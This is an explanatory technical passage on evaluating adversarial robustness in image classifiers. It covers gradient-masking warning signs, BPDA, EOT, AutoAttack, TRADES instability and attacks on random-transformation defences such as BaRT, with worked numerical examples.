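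Larger networks and more training data have since raised the best result on the same budget to 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached it in 2024 with a model that was trained on 300 million synthetic images and classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual because it includes a ten-step attack on every image. Scaling up further would soon become impractical, since they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

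The model still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). However, the leaderboard may lag behind research, since Bunzel found no model on it from after 2024. He also found that the CIFAR-10 models in its l-infinity ranking were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust model comes from AutoAttack alone, and BPDA has since lowered it. That model is MeanSparse, which removes small deviations of a trained network's internal features from their average. A feature close to its average then has a slope of zero, much like a rounded pixel value. RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 ranking show the results for three such models when evaluators repeated AutoAttack's PGD variants with BPDA.

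| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the addition seemed to bring a gain of one to two percentage points, but under the better attack the network did slightly worse with it than without it.

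Researchers now also run BPDA on their own models before publishing. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) describes a network with a step that sets small values to zero. Treating that step as the identity in the backward pass left the measured robustness about the same, which suggests that the step was not hiding the gradient. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) reports the opposite result for models that classify a picture from the weights of a small network fitted to it. These models had looked robust under ordinary PGD on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, but their accuracy dropped significantly under BPDA.

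## Tests for hidden gradients, 2018 to 2026

BPDA and EOT help only an attacker who already suspects that a defence hides its gradient. A failed run of PGD does not show that the gradient is hidden, so researchers compare several attacks and look for results that should not occur if the gradient is usable for the attack.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five such results in 2018:

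1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can, and has the gradient as well.
3. An attack with no limit on the change succeeds on fewer than 100% of images. Such an attacker could simply replace the picture with one of another class.
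4. Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Random noise is a very inefficient attack, so a working gradient should also lead to anything it finds.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate, although it permits every image that the smaller budget did.

Suppose the designers of a new CIFAR-10 defence report these results.

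| Attack | Budget in grey levels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 8 | 55% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 8 | 63% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 16 | 62% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 128 | 58% |
| Black-box search | 8 | 31% |
| 100,000 random points per image | 8 | 86% |

PGD lowers accuracy less than a single-step attack does, and the black-box search lowers it more than either. Doubling PGD's budget lowers accuracy by only one more percentage point. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 128 grey levels can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The model can give that grey picture only one label, so with ten equally common classes its true accuracy under attack is at most 10%, yet PGD leaves it at 58%. Random search lowers accuracy by only six points, but if it succeeded on any pictures where PGD failed, that is the fourth sign of hidden gradients, so the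 designers have to compare the two attacks picture by picture.

The table proves that PGD performed badly and that robust accuracy is at most 31%, but it does not show why PGD performed badly. A badly chosen step size or a programming mistake could give similar results. The designers should next compute the gradient twice for the same image. If the two gradients are identical and not zero, neither randomness nor a vanishing gradient explains the failure. If the loss also rises and falls many times within one grey level, the gradient describes only a tiny neighbourhood of the image, and the designers could estimate the slope over a wider area instead. If an attack using that estimate reduces accuracy to 2%, the defence was hiding its gradient.

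### Checking the gradient itself

The simplest check is whether there is a gradient at all. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) flag any image whose gradient is exactly zero or produces an error when computed.

A gradient that is not zero may still be wrong. Finite differences provide a second estimate of the slope from two runs of the model, without backpropagation:

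[ L(x + h·v) − L(x − h·v) ] / 2h ≈ v · ∇ₓL(x)

Here v is a direction, such as +1 or −1 chosen at random for each pixel value, and h is the distance moved along it. If the two sides differ greatly, the backpropagated gradient is a poor guide to how the loss changes. Using a random direction keeps the test short, because checking every value of a CIFAR-10 picture separately would take 6,144 runs.

Evaluators can miss a hidden gradient if h is too small. The earlier defence rounds pixel values to the nearest multiple of 10. Suppose that the loss is 0.1 when the classifier receives 110, 0.2 at 120 and 1.5 at 130, and that the pixel's value is 120. With h = 1, the defence rounds both 119 and 121 to 120, so the finite difference is zero, like the backpropagated slope. With h = 6, it rounds 114 to 110 and 126 to 130, and the finite difference is (1.5 − 0.1)/12, or about 0.12. Evaluators should therefore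 try several values of h, including some close to the budget.

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) reports this problem in a CIFAR-10 network with two-bit weights and activations. The Carlini–Wagner attack, with the straight-through estimator, cut the network's accuracy from 87% to 6%. ZOO, a version of the same attack that uses finite differences with a small h, only cut it to 83%. A tiny change to a pixel may leave every rounded activation unchanged, which gives a slope of zero, or it may push one to the next value, and dividing that jump by a tiny h gives an enormous slope. SPSA, which also works without gradients but uses an estimate better suited to noisy functions, cut accuracy to 0%.

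Evaluators can also plot the loss as they change the image in small steps in a fixed direction. A smooth curve suggests that the gradient is informative, while flat stretches separated by jumps suggest that it is not.

### Longer checklists and AutoAttack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, built the five signs into a much longer checklist. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise, to test whether an attack has run for long enough. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of eight grey levels usually need no more than 100 to 1,000 steps, although one case took a million. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Starting from at least ten random points also helps, because an attack from a single point may get stuck.

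They also recommend a transfer attack, which uses adversarial images made with a substitute model. The undefended version of the same network is a good substitute because its gradients are usable. If a defence makes random choices, evaluators should first hold those choices constant and confirm that the attack succeeds, then gradually restore the randomness. They should also count the defence as failing on an image if any attack succeeds, since different attacks often succeed on different images.

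Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass every item, and the original paper on PGD adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, had not completed them all. Croce and Hein found that designers who tried to follow the guidance could still overestimate the robustness of their defences. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each defence, so they designed AutoAttack to run without tuning.

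AutoAttack's version of PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget, or 16 grey levels for a budget of eight. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. It does the same if it kept the step size at the last check and has found no better image since.

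One of the two PGD variants maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(Zₖ − Zₘ) / (Z₁ − Z₃)

Zₖ is the logit of the correct class, Zₘ is the largest logit among the other classes, and Z₁ and Z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. For the dog picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, the DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves the DLR at −0.5 but makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish. The published model whose logits were too large had 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy variant and 41.16% under a targeted DLR variant.

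No single component was reliable. Another CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy variant, 35.82% under the black-box component, Square Attack, and 0% under the DLR variant. An evaluator who ran only the first two would see that the black-box attack lowered accuracy far more than the gradient-based one, but the DLR result shows that the gradients could still be useful with a better loss. On 49 models without randomness, the DLR variant was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best component, while the cross-entropy variant once trailed by 89 points.

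Random defences need a modified version of AutoAttack. It averages 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT, and its Square Attack component keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. Croce and Hein leave out the component that minimises the size of the change, because the images it produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can restore the correct label. In seven of nine tests, robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points below the published figure. For one random defence combined with adversarial training, it fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

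### Thirteen defences and their own attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 defences they selected from recent conferences. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Defence designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence.

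The k-winners-take-all defence breaks gradients on purpose by keeping each layer's k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. If a layer with k = 2 has activations of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.79, raising the last by 0.02 moves it into the top two and changes the second from 0.80 to 0. Small changes to the image therefore cause large jumps in the output. The strongest version keeps a tenth of each layer's activations.

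Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A plot of the loss along a random direction showed that changes of less than 0.1% made it jump between nearly flat stretches, so the gradient was correct on each stretch but did not predict the jumps. Their final attack estimated the average slope from 20,000 random perturbations per step, with a standard deviation of eight grey levels. After 100 steps, an ordinary network with the defence had 0% accuracy, compared with the 13.1% its designers had reported, and an adversarially trained one had 0.16%, compared with 50.0%. Adding the defence had made adversarial training much less effective.

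The formula in the paper averages backpropagated gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues had proposed finite differences. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, also describes the attack as using finite differences. They make more sense here because they include the jumps that individual gradients leave out.

AutoAttack gave clear reason to doubt the same defence but did not fully break it. On a version with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, the better PGD variant to 32.34%, and all the components together to 18.50%. Judging by the original figures, this was probably not the network Tramèr and colleagues attacked, so the difference in models may partly explain the gap between 18.50% and their 0.16%.

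Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, showed no obvious warning signs. It adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits change in an unusual way. This test can catch images from PGD, which have abnormally high confidence, and from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which lie abnormally close to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead created adversarial images whose logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector caught 17% of them, compared with the 71.4% its designers had reported for adversarial images. It caught none after Tramèr and colleagues added EOT to the matching objective. The earlier attacks had failed because they optimised the wrong objective, which may not be apparent from comparing their success rates.

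The fourth warning sign can also come from randomness in the classifier's scores. A classifier built from generative models kept some accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture grey. A few thousand random perturbations per image then cut its accuracy below 50%, but its scores varied so much that it mislabelled even an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time. Submitting the same picture repeatedly would eventually have produced an error too.

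### Testing the attack program

Pintor and colleagues test whether the attack itself ran properly. They describe six ways a gradient attack can fail and give an automatic indicator and a remedy for each.

| Failure | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average over random draws or nearby images |
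| Discarded success | An earlier step fooled the model but the last does not | Return the best image |
| Unfinished run | The best loss still changes by 1% or more in the last ten steps | More or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The image fools a substitute but not the real defence | Include the whole defence |
| Dead end | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The second indicator is the average relative change in loss over 100 points drawn within an l2 distance of 0.001. The fourth is the improvement over the last ten steps divided by the total range of the best loss so far. If an attack has lowered its loss from 2.0 to 0.50, and the best value ten steps earlier was 0.53, the fourth indicator is 0.03/1.50 = 2%, so the attack needs to continue.

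The PGD programs in four widely used libraries shared a fault that discarded successful attacks. They returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. The SecML-Torch tutorial shows the effect on k-winners-take-all, although with only five images. The model's accuracy was 100% with PGD from one of those libraries, 60% when the program kept the best image, and 20% when it also averaged gradients from 300 nearby points.

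The first two indicators need only a small sample of images and should be checked before the full attack. The next three are checked after it, and the last is for an attack that still fails without explanation. Pintor and colleagues compare the method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but does not prove that a program has none.

Another way to test an attack is to run it on a model that is known to have adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues had recommended trying new attacks on deliberately vulnerable models. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), by Zimmermann and colleagues, applies this idea to the defence under evaluation by planting an adversarial example for each test image. If an attack leaves 60% accuracy on the original defence but finds only 15 of 100 planted examples, the 60% is weak evidence of robustness. Finding all 100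 would make it stronger evidence, although natural adversarial examples might be harder to find than planted ones.

### A defence without any of the five signs

Athalye and colleagues had warned that their five signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not hide its gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a published defence that showed none of the signs but still hid its gradient.

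Parametric noise injection adds fresh random noise inside the network each time it runs. In its basic form, it replaces each weight v with v + α·η, where η comes from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. The network learns α during adversarial training. The defence's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues relied on that report rather than repeating the five tests, and ran attacks with and without averaging 25 gradients at each step. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of four grey levels.

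| Attack | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 82.02% |
| One step | 61.72% | 71.24% |
| One step, 25 gradients | – | 60.64% |
| Ten steps | 50.94% | 60.60% |
| Ten steps, 25 gradients | – | 44.50% |

The noise seems to add almost ten points of robustness under ordinary PGD, but the noisy network does six points worse than the plain one with averaging. The same reversal occurred in all 16 versions tested, including six based on a transformer, a different kind of network.

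Judging by the figures, the defence may have passed the tests because its gradients, though noisy, still point roughly the right way. Ten steps therefore beat one, and a larger budget should help. Black-box attacks gain no advantage because the noise disturbs them as well. The five signs are useful for spotting an attack that has stopped working, but this one was only 16 points weaker than it should have been. One step with 25 gradients did as well as ten steps with one gradient each, so the attack was weaker because each gradient was of poor quality. The noise probably weakened the attack used in training too, which would explain why the network became more accurate on unaltered pictures and less robust.

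Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the standard tests but warn that even this may not catch every case. The five signs are therefore useful evidence of hidden gradients, but a defense that shows none of them may still hide its gradients.

### Low-precision networks

Gradients can also become useless in networks that were not designed as defences. Quantised networks use only a few bits for each weight, and sometimes for each activation, so that they fit on small devices. Bernhard and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with one-bit weights and activations. It correctly classified 79% of unaltered pictures and 66% of those altered by either the fast gradient sign method or the basic iterative method. SPSA, which needs no gradient, cut its accuracy to 16%. With one-bit weights and ordinary activations, the basic iterative method cut accuracy to 7%, the same as for a full-precision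 network. The team concluded that low-precision activations, not low-precision weights, hide the gradient.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, did find hidden gradients in networks with one-bit weights. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0%, but the one-bit version kept 26.98%, or 17.91% when PGD used 20 random starts. The two papers' results may differ because Bernhard and colleagues kept the first and last layers at full precision, while Gupta and Ajanthan quantised every layer. On ImageNet, where networks usually keep those two layers at full precision, Gupta and Ajanthan found no hidden gradients either.

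Their CIFAR-10 network showed some warning signs but not others. Extra steps did not help PGD, and images computed on an ordinary network worked better than white-box attacks. A larger budget did raise the success rate, which they attribute to PGD's random starting point. A larger budget allows a larger random jump before PGD starts using the gradient.

The size of the logits caused the problem, so the remedy was to multiply them by a constant before computing the loss. The gradient vanishes if the logits are still too large, but it also shrinks if the constant is close to zero, so Gupta and Ajanthan gave two ways to choose a value in between. One uses the network's average sensitivity to its input and keeps the correct class's probability from getting too close to 1. The other picks the constant that makes the gradient change most when the input changes. With either method, PGD cut accuracy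 to 0% on all five types of one-bit-weight network they tried on CIFAR-10. On an adversarially trained one-bit network, the same scaling lowered accuracy only from 41.34% to about 40.7%, so most of that network's measured robustness did not come from vanishing gradients.

### TRADES

TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training from 2019, can also hide gradients by accident. It minimises

L(x, y) + β · max KL( p(x), p(x + δ) )

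The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, KL measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. The network learns to give similar probabilities to an image and its adversarial version, and β sets the weight of this goal. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. These two runs differed only in their random seed.

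| Run | Unaltered images | PGD, ten steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network looks better under PGD but is only about half as robust. This is especially misleading because researchers often save several versions during training and keep the one most accurate under PGD, which favours networks with hidden gradients.

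Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, this happened in all ten runs with batches of 128 images, in seven of ten with batches of 256 and in none with batches of 512. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size. With β = 6, only one run was unstable, and it used batches of 128. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where all runs used batches of 256. One run in six was unstable there at β = 1, and none were at higher values. These results cast doubt on particular settings of TRADES rather than on every network trained with it.

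The second term seems to be the cause. The training attack is designed to increase the difference between the two sets of probabilities, while the network is trained to reduce it. The network can keep the difference small by making the attack's gradient useless. In the unstable run, accuracy was briefly higher on the training attack's images than on unaltered ones.

To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much more the attack could gain if the loss were a straight slope:

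FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

Here g is the gradient at the attacked image x′, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of its entries. Suppose the budget is eight grey levels and the gradients for two pixel values are +0.02 and −0.01. If the attack raised the first value and lowered the second by eight levels each, FOSC is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, and following the gradient can't increase the loss any further within the budget. If it raised both by eight, FOSC is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, because lowering the second value would increase the loss. A high average FOSC suggests a jagged loss. However, a gradient of zero also gives a FOSC of zero, so the measure would miss networks whose gradients have vanished.

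Some unstable runs recovered on their own. In one example, accuracy on unaltered training images dipped slightly and FOSC fell to nearly zero within the same epoch (one pass through the training data). Li and colleagues think a difficult batch caused a large update that moved the network out of the jagged region. Their remedy imitates this by adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch if FOSC exceeded a threshold at the end of the previous one. It also never saves a network with a high FOSC as the best version. On the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in regular runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, as expected if the earlier figure was inflated. Larger batches and a higher β also reduce the risk of instability without changing the algorithm.

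*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) builds FOSC into a program that screens models before running computationally intensive attacks. The paper reports that the program correctly identified gradient masking in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure accounts for false alarms but not for models with hidden gradients that the program missed.

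## Defences that transform the input at random, 2019 to 2022

The random defences broken in 2018 mostly used one or two kinds of randomness, such as the position of a crop. Attackers could average over these with expectation over transformation (EOT), so some designers added more. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) combined 25 transformations and expected that no single perturbation would survive all their combinations. Their defence, BaRT, remained unbroken for about three years.

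### Twenty-five transformations

Before classifying a picture, the program chooses up to ten of the 25 transformations, draws new settings for each and applies them in random order.

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrouped | 5 | JPEG compression at a quality of 55 to 95 |
| Zoom | 2 | Cropping 10 to 50 pixels from each edge and enlarging the rest |
| Colour space | 4 | Shifting hue, saturation and brightness |
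| Contrast | 3 | Stretching the range of pixel values |
| Grey scale | 4 | Mixing the three colours into grey with random weights |
| Denoising | 7 | Blurring each colour by a different amount |

Raff and colleagues set the ranges by eye on ten pictures, keeping the transformations mild enough that they could still recognise each picture. They then retrained a ResNet-50 on transformed images. The team reports in NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* that it could defeat every transformation used alone. The combination did much better on ImageNet against PGD with EOT and BPDA.

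| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 78% | 1.5% |
| BaRT, five transformations | 65% | 16% |
| BaRT, ten transformations | 65% | 36% |

The paper's claimed 24-fold improvement, its headline result, is the ratio of 36% to 1.5%. This comparison makes BaRT look better than it should, because the Inception network was trained on single-step attacks, and such training gives little protection against PGD.

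Raff and colleagues also looked for hidden gradients. The gradients had neither vanished nor exploded. With five transformations, raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 520 lowered accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%. With ten transformations, however, successive gradients were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.016 (ignoring sign), compared with 0.37 for one transformation. They took this as evidence that no perturbation could work against so many transformations at once, but gradients that are too noisy would produce the same pattern.

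Few outsiders could check BaRT's results. According to NVIDIA, running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, a machine built for training neural networks. The team could not release its code or trained models, so anyone who wanted to attack BaRT had to rebuild it first.

### How many draws a gradient needs

The error in EOT's estimate of the gradient shrinks slowly as the number of draws grows. The variances of independent draws add up. If one draw has standard deviation σ, the sum of n draws has variance nσ², and their average has variance σ²/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is therefore

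standard error = σ / √n

The gradient of the pixel in the earlier example is equally likely to be +3 or −1. Its mean is 1 and each draw lies 2 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 2.

| Draws | Standard error | Chance of the wrong sign | Chance of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 6% | 25% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1% | 3% |

Halving the error takes four times as many draws. That is manageable here, but the number needed rises steeply as the gradients vary more between draws. If the two gradients were +21 and −19, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be 20, and a standard error of 0.5 would take 1,600 draws.

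The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the noise in the attack on BaRT. Suppose the true gradient has length s and stays the same for two steps, and the noise in each draw has a typical length of σ. Two independent estimates, each averaged over n draws, then have a cosine similarity of about s²/(s² + σ²/n). With the 40 draws that Raff and colleagues used, a similarity of 0.016 means the noise in one draw was about 50 times as long as the gradient. Raising the similarity to 0.5 would have taken about 2,500 draws per step. The noise may have been smaller, because changes in the true gradient between steps also lower the similarity.

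### The average loss and the loss of the average

Many random defences run the classifier on several transformed copies of a picture x′ and average the resulting class probabilities p(t(x′)), where t is the transformation. EOT, as attackers usually apply it, instead averages the loss L over the transformed copies.

Average loss: E[ L(p(t(x′)), y) ]

Loss of the average prediction: L( E[p(t(x′))], y )

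The second matches a defence that averages its outputs. Suppose a classifier labels every image as either a dog or a cat, two transformations are equally likely, and an attacker can choose between two altered pictures of a dog.

| Picture | Probability of dog, first transformation | Second transformation | Average probability | Average loss | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 2.30 | 0.68 |
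| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss chooses A, because one very confident mistake outweighs everything else, even though the defence still labels A a dog and labels B a cat. The loss of the average correctly ranks B above A. In targeted EOT, by contrast, averaging logarithms favoured images that work under every transformation, because the attacker was raising the target label's probability instead of lowering the correct label's.

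Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, drew this distinction for classifiers that average over random noise. They described maximising the average loss as a search for an adversarial example of the underlying network that is robust to noise, and maximising the loss of the average as a direct attack on the averaged classifier.

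The choice also affects how much each transformation contributes to the attack's gradient. To change the label of picture A, the attacker needs to make progress under the first transformation, where the classifier is still right. The cross-entropy gradient has a weight of p − 1 for the correct class, which is −0.001 under the first transformation and −0.99 under the second. The gradient of the average loss therefore comes almost entirely from the second transformation, which already fools the classifier. Using the loss of the average probability reduces the imbalance from about 990 to 1 to about 10 to 1. If the attacker instead averages the logits and maximises the wrong class's logit minus the right class's, both transformations count equally.

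### The attack of 2022

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT with 26 transformations. They tested it on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, at a budget of 16 grey levels.

For BPDA, Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and backpropagated through that network, even where the transformation had a usable gradient of its own. Sitawarin and colleagues first compared this method with other ways of computing the gradient, using 40 steps of PGD with EOT for each.

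| Gradient used | Accuracy, all 26 transformations | Accuracy, the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained imitations for most transformations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where available, imitations elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.06% |

The imitations did worse than treating every transformation as absent. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, whereas cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel-wide picture can move its contents much farther. The team had also trained the imitations on unaltered pictures, but during the attack most of them received pictures already altered by other transformations. With ten transformations in a row, one bad approximation can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

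Sitawarin and colleagues designed their own defence for their main experiment to avoid attacking a badly tuned one. They started with 33 transformations, replaced the steps that had no useful gradient with smooth versions, and used an automatic search to choose the settings that gave the highest accuracy under attack. The Imagenette version applies 14 of the 18 remaining transformations to each copy of a picture and averages the probabilities over 20 copies.

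The attack on it combines several ways of making the gradient less noisy or coping with the noise that remains:

- It averages the logits over ten draws and maximises the gap between the largest wrong logit and the correct one.
- It uses the same sequence of transformations for all ten draws in a step, varying only their settings.
- It halves the gradient that flows through the main layers of the ResNet, which gives more influence to the shortcuts around them.
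- It carries momentum from earlier steps, combining several running averages of past gradients with different memory lengths.

Fixing the sequence biases each step's gradient, but it cut accuracy under ordinary EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%. The variance of the gradient's signs fell from 0.97 to 0.94. For values of +1 and −1, variance is 1 minus the square of the mean, so a single draw went from agreeing with the majority on a typical pixel roughly 59% of the time to roughly 62%. Chance alone would give 50%, so this small drop in variance means the useful part of the signal grew by about two fifths.

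| Attack | Imagenette, 16 levels | CIFAR-10, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with ten draws | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

Each part of the attack mattered. With the momentum method but the old loss, accuracy on Imagenette fell to 23%, and with the new loss and the gradient change but no momentum, it fell to 51%. Extra draws alone were not enough to make the standard attack effective. In 200 steps it left 74.8% accuracy with five draws and 76.1% with twenty, while averaging the logits over the same numbers of draws left 70.7% and 62.5%. AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops at the first misclassification, which may result from a lucky draw.

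The fall from 70% to 6% applies to this tuned defence, not to BaRT. On the rebuilt BaRT, the lowest figure is 25%, from a short attack without the new techniques, and Sitawarin and colleagues did not report the full attack on its non-differentiable transformations. Their results still show that BaRT's original evaluation was far too weak, and that a defence of the same kind can look strong under EOT yet have almost no robustness.

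On CIFAR-10, the standard attack caused most of the drop in accuracy, and the new one lowered it by only four more points. The random defence provided some robustness there, since an ordinary network scores 0% at this budget. But it reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.10% to 81.12%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues reduced that accuracy by about the same amount and gave 45.30% robust accuracy in the same tests. Training the random defence on adversarial examples raised its robust accuracy to 41.30% on CIFAR-10, but only to 8.68% on Imagenette. The attack used in training ran for 50 steps, whereas the new attack needs more than a thousand on Imagenette before its results level off.

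### More steps instead of more draws

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues asked whether attackers had needed EOT at all. They took the published attack code for five defences, set it to use one random draw per step, and adjusted the number and size of the steps. Here are four of the five.

| Defence | Steps × draws in the published attack | Success | Steps with one draw each | Success |
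|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| The Odds are Odd | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The single-draw attack on resizing and padding took 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. The result for activation pruning warrants some caution because the published code originally attacked an inaccurate copy of that defence.

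Single draws can suffice because the steps themselves average over the randomness. A convergence result that Sitawarin and colleagues cite makes the trade-off explicit. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after T steps is of the order

1/T + σ/√T

With n draws per step, σ becomes σ/√n. If the attacker can afford C gradients in total, then T = C/n, and the error becomes

n/C + σ/√C

The second term no longer contains n, so noise harms the attack equally whether the attacker uses 1,000 gradients for 1,000 steps with one draw each or for 100 steps with ten draws each. But the first term is ten times larger with 100 steps, so by this reasoning one draw per step is best.

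However, the result assumes that steps are proportional to the gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so with one random draw per step it makes progress only on pixels where one sign is more common across draws.

Suppose a pixel's gradient is positive in 60% of draws and the budget is eight grey levels. With steps of two levels, the pixel soon reaches a limit and moves back, and its position stops reflecting earlier draws. In the long run it averages about 4.5 levels above its original value. With steps of half a level, its position reflects many more draws and it averages about seven levels above. Small steps therefore give some of the benefit of extra draws, but the attack needs more steps.

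Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off between attack steps and random draws per step by holding the total number of gradients constant. Against random rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, 50 steps with one draw and ten steps with five draws both succeeded on every image in untargeted attacks and on 99.0% in targeted ones. EOT, which averages gradients over several draws, helped against much stronger randomness. When the defence added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 128 grey levels, 100 steps with ten draws reached the target label on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw.

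These experiments weaken the belief that an attacker needs something more elaborate than ordinary PGD to overcome random preprocessing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that EOT is still necessary for evaluating a defence.

### Why retraining removes the protection

A network trained on ordinary photographs makes many mistakes on heavily transformed ones. Designers therefore retrain it on transformed photographs to give the same answer whatever the transformation. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the defence. If the classifier F gives F(t(x)) = F(x) for every transformation t and every image x, including adversarial ones, then transforming the input doesn't change the output, and an attacker can ignore the transformation.

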